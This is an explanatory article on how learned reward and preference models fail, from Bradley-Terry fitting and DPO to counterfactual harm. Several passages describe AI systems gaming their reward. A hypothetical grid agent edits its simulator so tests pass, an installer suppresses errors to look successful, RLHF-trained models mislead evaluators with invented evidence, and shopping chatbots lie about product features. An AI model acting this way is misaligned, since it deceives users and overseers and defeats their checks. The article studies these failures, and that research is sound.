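# Failure modes of learned reward and preference models for AI systems

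## How reward models are built and the two ways they fail

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's output with a single number, which is higher for outputs that people would judge better. Developers then train the system to raise that number. They use this method when nobody can define a good output in code. A program can check whether a sum is right, for example, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. The usual version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

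### From comparisons to a trained policy

The system being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible output. It usually starts as a language model that can already answer questions because developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers.

1. Developers take many prompts and sample two or more outputs from the policy for each.
2. They show the outputs to labellers, who are people or AI models standing in for people, and ask which output is better.
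3. They fit a reward model to the answers.
4. They train the policy to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

The standard early example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to Lambert, its reward model used 33,000 prompts and the final training step used 31,000. Labellers ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, so a prompt with nine outputs yielded 36 pairs. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

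Getting from "A is better than B" to a number for each requires an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical tool for ranking competitors from match results. For a prompt x and outputs A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it to lower the average of this loss over all comparisons:

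loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is small when the preferred output scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed.

Suppose 100 labellers compare A and B, and 75 choose A. Let d be A's score minus B's. The average loss is −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.75, so the loss is smallest where σ(d) = 0.75, which gives d = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, about 1.10. A 90–10 split would give ln 9, about 2.20.

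The gap between two outputs' rewards is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the assumptions needed for the formula to hold for human labels. Each output has a definite true value, each labeller perceives that value with some personal bias, and the difference between a labeller's biases on the two outputs follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the gap measures how reliably labellers agree on which output is better, which need not reflect how much the choice matters. Labellers might prefer a correctly spelt greeting to a misspelt one by 99 to 1, a gap of 4.60, but prefer a correct medical answer to one with a subtly wrong dose by only 60 to 40, a gap of 0.41.

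The last step is to train the policy, written π, to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an output sampled from π, and π₀ is the policy at the start. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on outputs that π₀ rarely produced. The number β sets the price of that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution, which others had derived before them:

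π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In the 75–25 example, if the starting policy produces A and B equally often, then with β = 1 the trained policy produces A three times as often as B, the same ratio as among the labellers. With β = 0.1 the ratio is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. The same labels can therefore produce a mild preference for A or near certainty, depending on β, which no labeller chose. Actual training only approximates this solution. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. A penalty that is too weak makes overoptimisation more likely, in which the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse.

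### What comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant c to the scores of both outputs doesn't change the predicted preference or the loss, because the gap between the scores stays the same: (r(x, A) + c) − (r(x, B) + c) = r(x, A) − r(x, B). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the KL penalty. In the formula above, the policy stays the same because the extra factor multiplies both Z(x) and every output's weight, so it cancels.

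Comparing outputs for the same prompt determines the differences between their scores, but not the scores' absolute levels. If both outputs are bad, the labels record only which is less bad. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, but this is only a convention, and a score of zero does not separate good answers from bad ones.

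*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to decide whether this ambiguity matters. It is harmless if all the reward functions that would have produced the same data lead to the same result in the intended use. Training a policy under the KL penalty passes this test. Withholding every answer that scores below zero fails it, and so does using the scores to find the prompts on which a system does worst, because both uses depend on the absolute level of the scores.

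One repair is to ask labellers to compare answers to different prompts. Enough of these comparisons would also determine the differences in reward between prompts, leaving only one arbitrary constant for the whole model. Sun and colleagues favour such comparisons for a different reason, because they find no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within a prompt. But the labeller's task is stranger, since it may mean weighing a poem against tax advice.

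### Variants, and where developers use them

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the best policy for the score instead, and get

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The remaining loss is written entirely in terms of the policy's probabilities, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. The log-ratio acts as an implicit reward, so DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and any flaws it has. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, identify two approximations in RLHF. It reduces pairwise preferences to single scores, and it relies on a reward model fitted to finite data to generalise to new outputs. They credit DPO with addressing the second.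 That seems to give DPO too much credit, since a policy fitted to a finite set of comparisons also has to generalise beyond them.

A pairwise preference model takes two outputs together and predicts which one people prefer, instead of scoring each output separately. This lets it represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The policy is then trained to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy.

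An AI judge can label comparisons or supply the reward itself. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, a language model reads a written principle and picks which of two outputs fits it better, and the remaining steps go ahead as usual. A judge can also supply the reward by marking an output against a rubric. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its hard rules include listing exactly five artefacts and choosing each from a different culture and period, while softer principles cover clarity and style. Unlike a comparison, a rubric gives an output an absolute score, such as nine criteria met out of ten. But a quality missing from the rubric adds nothing to the reward unless another criterion happens to capture it.

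As of 2026, developers use learned rewards for part of a language model's final training. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, they increasingly use the result of that check as the reward. According to Lambert, developers still use learned rewards for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, and the use of rubrics has spread to tasks such as scientific reasoning, long-form writing and research reports. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, ends with a stage that combines checkable problems with preference reward models. The companies behind the most complex models do not publish full recipes, so it is uncertain how much of their training relies on learned rewards.

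### Estimation failure and specification failure

An estimation failure occurs when a fitted score is wrong because the data were too few or too poor. More or better data of the same kind would remove it. If only 20 labellers see the earlier pair, on which 75% of people prefer A, sampling luck will often put the observed share anywhere between 65% and 85%, and the fitted gap anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.7. With 2,000 labellers, the same amount of luck would keep the gap between about 1.05 and 1.15.

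Real datasets are much sparser than that. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots. The leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, whereas in reward modelling an output typically appears in only one. A single comparison gives almost no information about how much better one output is than the other, so a reward model can work only by pooling evidence from outputs with similar features. Encouragingly, Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's error in predicting preferences shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, provided that smoothness conditions hold and training comes close enough to the best fit.

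That theorem assumes that a true score exists and that it depends only on the features the network receives. If either assumption is false, the result is a specification failure, an error that unlimited correct answers to the same question would not remove.

A reward model cannot account for a harm that its input doesn't show. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a meeting room for ten o'clock. One version of the assistant finds a free room, while another cancels a colleague's booking. Both report "Your room is booked for ten", and the labellers and the reward model are given only the report. Because the two inputs are identical, they must get the same score, and adding more careful labellers would not change that. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, a reward function that counts the colleague's lost room and one that ignores it would produce exactly the same labels, even though they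 reward different behaviour.

A person's preferences can also be impossible to represent with a single score for each option. Suppose a woman prefers the first of three flats to the second because it is cheaper, the second to the third because it is closer to work, and the third to the first because it gets the sun. No three scores can rank the first flat above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. If she makes each of these choices 75% of the time, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three flats the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Collecting more of her answers doesn't fix this, because the estimated scores only get closer to equal.

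Comparing the model's predictions with fresh labels reveals the failure in the flats example, because the model predicts 50% where the labels show 75%. The same check doesn't reveal the failure in the meeting room example, because the fresh labels also don't reflect the cancelled booking. A reward model can predict those labels as well as anyone could and still not account for the cancellation.

The word "correct" in the definition matters because more labels do not always fix an estimation failure. Suppose hurried labellers favour long answers whatever their content. This is an estimation failure, because careful labels for the same question would fix it. It can look like a specification failure because another million hurried labels would not help. The same applies to an AI judge that favours its own prose. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased and AI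 labels are the reverse, so collecting more labels from one AI judge may fix very little, even if it was asked a good question.

Pitis (2023), in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, sorts the problems differently, into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. Misspecification is the same as specification failure, and misgeneralisation is often an estimation failure. Ambiguous preferences could be either, because some ambiguity goes away when labellers get more time and some exists because people have no settled ranking to report. The two-way division is cruder, but it helps more directly in choosing a fix. Buying more labels is a sensible response to an estimation failure but wastes money on a specification failure, which requires changing the inputs, the question or the form of the score.

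Those choices mostly come early. Whoever builds a reward model has to decide, roughly in this order:

- what the model and its labellers can see;
- whether harm means a bad outcome or an outcome worse than would otherwise have happened;
- whether one number can hold the ranking people give;
- what to record when people do not rank two options at all;
- how to combine the judgements of people who disagree.

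Only then can anyone fit the model, test it and train a policy against it. Even if no step distorted the score, what people prefer in a comparison might not be what is good for them.

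## Harms outside what the model or its labellers can see

Developers choose what information a reward model receives and what labellers see before they judge. Either choice can leave out a harm, and in the meeting room example both left out the cancelled booking.

Suppose the developers now show labellers the assistant's full log of actions, but the reward model still receives only the report. Labellers prefer a harmless booking to the reply "No room is free" 90% of the time, and prefer that reply to a booking that displaced a colleague 90% of the time. If one booking in ten displaced someone, the report "Your room is booked for ten" wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of its comparisons. The fitted score gap between the two replies is then ln(0.82/0.18), about 1.52, instead of ln 9, about 2.20. The score falls by the same amount for every booking, whether or not it displaced someone, so training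 gives the policy no reason to prefer a free room.

This mismatch shows up in the labels, because labellers seem to disagree about identical inputs. The opposite mismatch, where the model reads the log and the labellers see only the report, is harder to notice because the labels look consistent. Those labels contain no information about the cancellation.

### What the score leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Contracts leave things out partly because they are badly drafted, but mostly because a complete contract would be impossible or too expensive to write. The paper argues that rewards are incomplete for the same reasons, and also because engineering limits which rewards a learning system can use. On this view, designers should plan for a permanent gap between the reward and what people want.

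Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when such a gap does damage. They describe the world by a list of attributes, and a person is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and it keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum.

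Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends up at its minimum. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

Suppose an assistant divides a household budget of 10 between food (a) and heating (b). The household's welfare is ln a + ln b, but the proxy counts only food.

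| Food (the proxy) | Heating | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The last step raises the proxy by 0.09 and lowers welfare by 2.29. Early results can also be misleading. If the household had started with 2 for food and 8 for heating, the assistant would at first have raised welfare from 2.77 to 3.22 by shifting money to food, and a developer who checked then would have concluded that the proxy worked.

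The second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). The second is that some ignored attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the first condition holds if and only if, for any level u, any proxy of this kind and any attribute it ignores, some floor is low enough that optimisation drives utility to u or below.

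The household meets the first condition if we measure food and heating by their logarithms, which can fall without limit, as the theorem requires. Neither logarithm can exceed ln 10, so if their sum is at least u, each is at least u − ln 10.

An incomplete proxy may be harmless if either condition changes. If welfare were simply a + b, every way of spending the budget would give 10, and ignoring heating would do no harm. If the household started at (2, 8) and a fixed contract kept heating at 3 or more, the assistant would stop at (7, 3), where welfare is 3.04, higher than at the start. The theorem also assumes a fixed proxy and a system that optimises it without limit, whereas developers usually stop training early or penalise movement from the starting policy.

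Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two fixes. The first is for the system to hold every ignored attribute constant. It then can't do this kind of damage, because every gain in the proxy is a real gain, but it would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The second is to revise the proxy as the world changes. At (9, 1), the marginal value of heating is nine times that of food, so the household should switch the proxy to heating.

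They prove that repeated revisions of this kind keep improving outcomes if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy, and if it cuts attributes the proxy ignores only to raise those it counts. Without the second condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to turn the system off at once.

### People outside the conversation and harms that come later

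Some attributes are more likely to be left out of the proxy than others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts, whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting point, and the same would have happened with any other pair of attributes. Omitting community well-being is a particular problem because it includes the well-being of people who never use the system and so leave no clicks.

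Labellers have a similar blind spot. They read the user's prompt and the system's reply, and usually nobody else's side of the matter. Sometimes the harm to an outsider is visible in the text, for example when a user asks for a false accusation against a named neighbour. Often it isn't. A navigation assistant that sends every driver down the same quiet street saves each of them two minutes, and each reply looks good on its own. The harm to residents depends on the number of drivers, which appears in no single conversation, so a model that scores conversations one at a time can't subtract it. A traffic count would have to become an input, and the labelling question would have to mention the residents. (Someone would also have to decide whether to count all the traffic or only the traffic that would not otherwise have been there.)

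A reward model and its labellers can also miss harms that occur after they make their judgement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise its reward but make a catastrophic blackout more likely, and many people who have never heard of the agent would lose power.

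Developers could patch this reward by protecting the thresholds and the simulator. Marklund and colleagues agree that any one failure is usually easy to patch once someone has identified it. Their worry is that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and they turn this into a lower bound on how much a designer has to communicate. The agent in their model knows its environment and chooses whatever maximises a fixed proxy reward. If the result is to be acceptable on average, then

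information needed, in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance that a capable agent would have of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the lowest acceptable value, V, lies above ε, which is roughly the value people would get from an agent that maximised an arbitrary reward:

D = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

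The factor 1/p appears because the reward has to identify many safe outcomes, in case any one of them turns out to be unattainable.

With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, D is 2.33 and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. An answer of "A" or "B" carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is more than the 1.7 million on the chatbot leaderboard that Sun and colleagues describe, but collecting that many does not look impossible.

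Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger number, suggesting that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, not on the length of a full description. If one outcome in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to pick one out. The requirement is therefore prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, which the theorem doesn't establish.

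The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another is. But reward models are useful because they generalise. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still assumes that the groups' values are independent of one another.

The bound applies even if the reward function can read the entire outcome. In that case, the problem is that the designer hasn't conveyed enough about what people want. More correct data would fix this, so it is an estimation failure, though collecting enough data may be impractical. Giving the reward function more inputs would not help and might increase the number of outcomes that the labels have to cover.

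### Scores based on what labellers believe

Labellers who can't see everything the system did have to guess the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what a reward model learns from those guesses. Let s be the full course of events, G(s) its true value, and o the part that the labeller observes, such as a log. On seeing o, the labeller assigns a probability B(s′ | o) to each course of events s′ that might lie behind it. The labeller then judges the log by its expected value:

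G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Suppose labellers compare logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the same events always produce the same log. Standard reward modelling with unlimited data then recovers G_obs up to a constant, so the learned score is the labeller's belief about how well things went. This is a specification failure, because more labels only make the estimate of that belief more precise. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

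The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user discovers it later. Not trying is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention the software, the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried. The labeller therefore values such a log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

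| Action | True average value | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Install with errors visible | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 | 2 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.75 |
| Do not install | 0 | −0.5 |

Training against this score produces an assistant that suppresses errors, although users would be better off if it left them visible.

Lang and colleagues describe such cases with two quantities. The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaging each over everything a policy does gives E⁺ and E⁻. They then define two failures relative to a reference policy:

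- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher average learned score.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower true value.

Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. In the table, suppressing errors is deceptive inflation because it raises E⁺ from 0 to 2.25 and the learned score from 2 to 2.75.

Overjustification means that a policy gives up too much true value to look good to the labeller. Suppose another package always installs successfully. A quiet installation is worth 6 and leaves a silent log. A verbose one is worth 5, because the user has to scroll through pages of output. If the labeller thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a successful installation or no attempt, the quiet installation scores only 3 and the verbose one scores 5. The policy therefore learns to be verbose, which reduces E⁻ from 3 to 0 but also reduces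 the true value from 6 to 5.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Under that assumption, a policy that is best by learned score but not by true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is best by true value but not by learned score.

This is because a policy's average learned score equals its true value plus E⁺ minus E⁻. The second policy has a higher score and a lower true value, so it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ with a higher score is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ with a lower true value is overjustification.

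The theorem doesn't specify the size of the loss, which depends on what labellers assume. In the first example, suppressing errors no longer raises the agent's score once the labeller thinks a silent log has more than a 40% chance of hiding a failure. General suspicion doesn't solve the problem, though, because suspicion is why verbose logs score higher in the second example. If the labeller there were instead more than five-sixths confident that silence meant success, verbosity would no longer raise the score, but skipping the installation would score as well as doing it. Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents on problems of this kind, and the agents switched behaviour at almost exactly the predicted thresholds.

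### Wrong answers that persuade

Labellers can also miss a fault in the output they are shown. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers took outputs from open seven-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning.

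The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models, one fitted to judgements of the same kind of task and the other to general preferences from a public chatbot site. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

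| Reward used in training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the rise. Evaluators didn't reduce their effort either. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained for actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

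The trained model's arguments were more consistent than the earlier model's, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

Giving labellers more time would probably help, because this is in principle an estimation failure, but it may not be enough. The task-specific reward model had been fitted to judgements made without a time limit, and training against it still produced a large rise in accepted errors. The policy found wrong answers that the reward model scored highly, and those answers also convinced people in a hurry.

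### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to ask for the judgement later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see the features of three products, while the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper has a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and may buy one product or none. The shopper's utility is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowers it.

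A rating given straight after the conversation depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence that expectation by lying. Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, therefore simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the requirement, and collects the rating afterwards. Even an imperfect simulation can help if it doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, because the chatbot then can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. In the installation example, a labeller who had tried to use the software would have discovered the failure that the log didn't show.

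A language model played both the shopper and the labeller during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction and true utility both rose with hindsight ratings.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Immediate ratings on a five-point scale did not show which chatbot was better, averaging 3.74 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, the average ratings were 2.65 and 3.71 respectively. Average utility was −0.16 against 0.43, and 64% of buyers against 23% chose to return the product, which was the study's measure of regret.

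This result fits what Wen and colleagues found, but it comes from a different task, in which people had to act on the advice, so it isn't a replication. Both experiments used models that are small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. Hindsight also works unusually well in the shopping task, because the outcome arrives at once and affects only the buyer. Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase could still be rated well.

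### What each repair costs

Adding inputs is the most direct fix and often the easiest. If the assistant already records its actions, giving the log to both the reward model and the labellers makes the cancelled booking visible. But this makes the inputs longer, takes more time to read and exposes more private information, including information about people who never agreed to take part. It also only works for harms that someone thought to record. A longer log can even make things worse if labellers don't have time to read it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

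Delayed feedback doesn't require anyone to list the harms in advance, but it means waiting for them to occur and, if the consequences are real, letting people suffer them. Simulation avoids both, but it can again leave harms out, since a simulator that models only the buyer can't reveal harm to a neighbour. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long causal chains. Such a simulation would probably do little for the electricity grid, where the harm depends on a rare event years later.

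Modelling what labellers believe requires no new observations. If developers knew B(s′ | o), the probability a labeller who sees o assigns to s′, they could include it in the loss and try to infer the true values behind the labeller's judgements. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had failed, and it produced the best policy in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the labels in that case didn't determine the right answer.

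The installation example shows the remaining ambiguity. A successful installation may leave the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the labeller thinks the two are equally likely and values the log at 6, the labels determine only the average of the two values. Both could be worth 6, or the honest method could be worth 0 and the one that suppresses errors 12. A policy trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors even though the model of the labeller was exactly right. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about the labeller's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. Real labellers' beliefs also differ, and nobody has a full list of the events they might be imagining.

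AI assistance is meant to help labellers catch the kind of errors that Wen and colleagues found. An AI model can break a task into parts, write tests, criticise an answer or argue the other side. This takes computing time and some labeller time, but little compared with having experts work without a time limit. Wen and colleagues note that most such methods had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors, so the evidence that they would catch them is weak.

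They also tried a method that reads a model's internal activations to detect bad outputs. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. Asking the policy what happened would take even less effort, but developers would need a way to tell whether its answers were true.

Lang and colleagues point to a compromise that combines many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information. In the installation example, a developer could rerun a small sample of silent logs with error messages switched on, learn how often silence hides a failure, and tell labellers the rate. The developer would need to take new samples as training proceeds, because the rate will rise if the policy learns to suppress errors.

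## Harms that depend on what would otherwise have happened

Labellers who can see everything an assistant did still can't see what would have happened if it had acted differently, and sometimes the harm depends on that. Suppose an assistant cancels a colleague's room booking, but she is ill at home and would never have used the room. The cancellation did her no harm, but the log looks the same as it would if she had lost her meeting.

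In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define harm by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and ask which objectives can take harm into account. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome that occurred. A reward model whose inputs are a prompt, a reply and a record of the results is factual, however good its labels are.

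### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of those survive anyway, so the survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Its survival rate is also 80%, so an objective that counts survivors gives both treatments the same score.

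Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but treatment 2 also kills some people who would have lived. Assuming the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to survive the disease, half of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated, so 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all patients die because of treatment 2. The figure would be zero if the allergy occurred only in people whom the disease would have killed, and 20% if it occurred only in people who would have recovered.

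To turn this into a number that a system can optimise, Richens and colleagues compare each action with a default action, written ā. Let x be the context, a the action, y the actual outcome and U the person's utility. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = sum over y\* of P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

Here y\* ranges over the outcomes that the default might have produced for this same person, given what actually happened. The maximum means that only losses count. Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Every difference in utility is either a gain or a loss, so on average

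utility of a − utility of ā = benefit of a − harm of a

Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both raise average utility by 0.3, the benefit minus the harm, so a system that maximises utility will accept one extra unit of harm for one extra unit of benefit.

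The harm-penalised objective is U − λh, where λ is the extra weight on harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The objective can still favour a treatment that causes harm. If treatment 2 cured 85% of patients and killed 15%, its average utility would be 0.85 and its harm 0.075, and it would score higher than treatment 1 for any λ below about 0.67.

Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. An assistant whose objective subtracts a multiple of the variance never adds the $10, whatever the multiple. The objective penalises ordinary market swings as if the assistant had caused them, so the assistant favours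 shrinking or cancelling the investment. With the harm-penalised objective, the assistant adds the $10 when λ is above about 12 and multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is lower.

### What the theorem proves

Labellers could mark deaths after treatment 2 more harshly than deaths after treatment 1. A reward model fitted to those labels would score treatment 1 higher and would still be a factual objective. The theorem concerns what happens to such an objective when the world changes.

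Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and strictly less expected harm. Their Theorem 4 applies to a context with a default action and two others, where the best outcome of each action is better for the person than the worst outcome of either of the others. For any factual objective, including one learned from human feedback, there is some shift in how actions lead to outcomes that can make a policy that maximises the objective strictly harmful, even if the policy is retrained after the shift.

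The proof constructs two environments with identical outcome statistics. For example, in two hospitals, North and South, half of untreated patients survive, and 80% survive with either treatment. In North, treatment 2 causes allergic deaths and treatment 1 is harmless. In South, it is the other way round. A factual objective gives each treatment the same average score in North as in South, because the outcome frequencies are the same. If it ranks treatment 1 higher, it is wrong in South, and if it ranks treatment 2 higher, it is wrong in North. If it ranks them equally, it allows the harmful choice in both.

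The harm-penalised objective passes this test in every environment for any λ above zero, because an action with less harm and no less utility always scores higher. But computing the objective requires knowing which hospital the decision is made in.

The theorem proves that a damaging shift exists, but not that such shifts are common or that the extra harm would be large. It also assumes that the objective stays fixed. Developers who learned that the allergy now came from treatment 1 could change the labels and fit a new reward model, although they could not tell from the survival figures alone that they needed to.

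The statement also needs a qualification, because the proof restricts the agent to a choice between two options at a time. Without that restriction, an objective that assigns a reward of 1 to the default action and 0 to anything else is a counterexample. An agent maximizing it always picks the default, which by definition does no harm relative to itself. A system that never departs from the default is of little use, so the exception matters more for the wording of the statement than for practice.

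Within those limits, this is a specification failure. More outcome records from North and South would only confirm that the two hospitals look alike.

### The drug-dose study

Richens and colleagues also applied their objective to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used an existing model of how symptoms respond to dose, fitted to randomised trial data, and measured harm against a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They found that lower doses could halve the expected harm with a 0.2% loss of average improvement, or cut it by 90% with a 2% loss.

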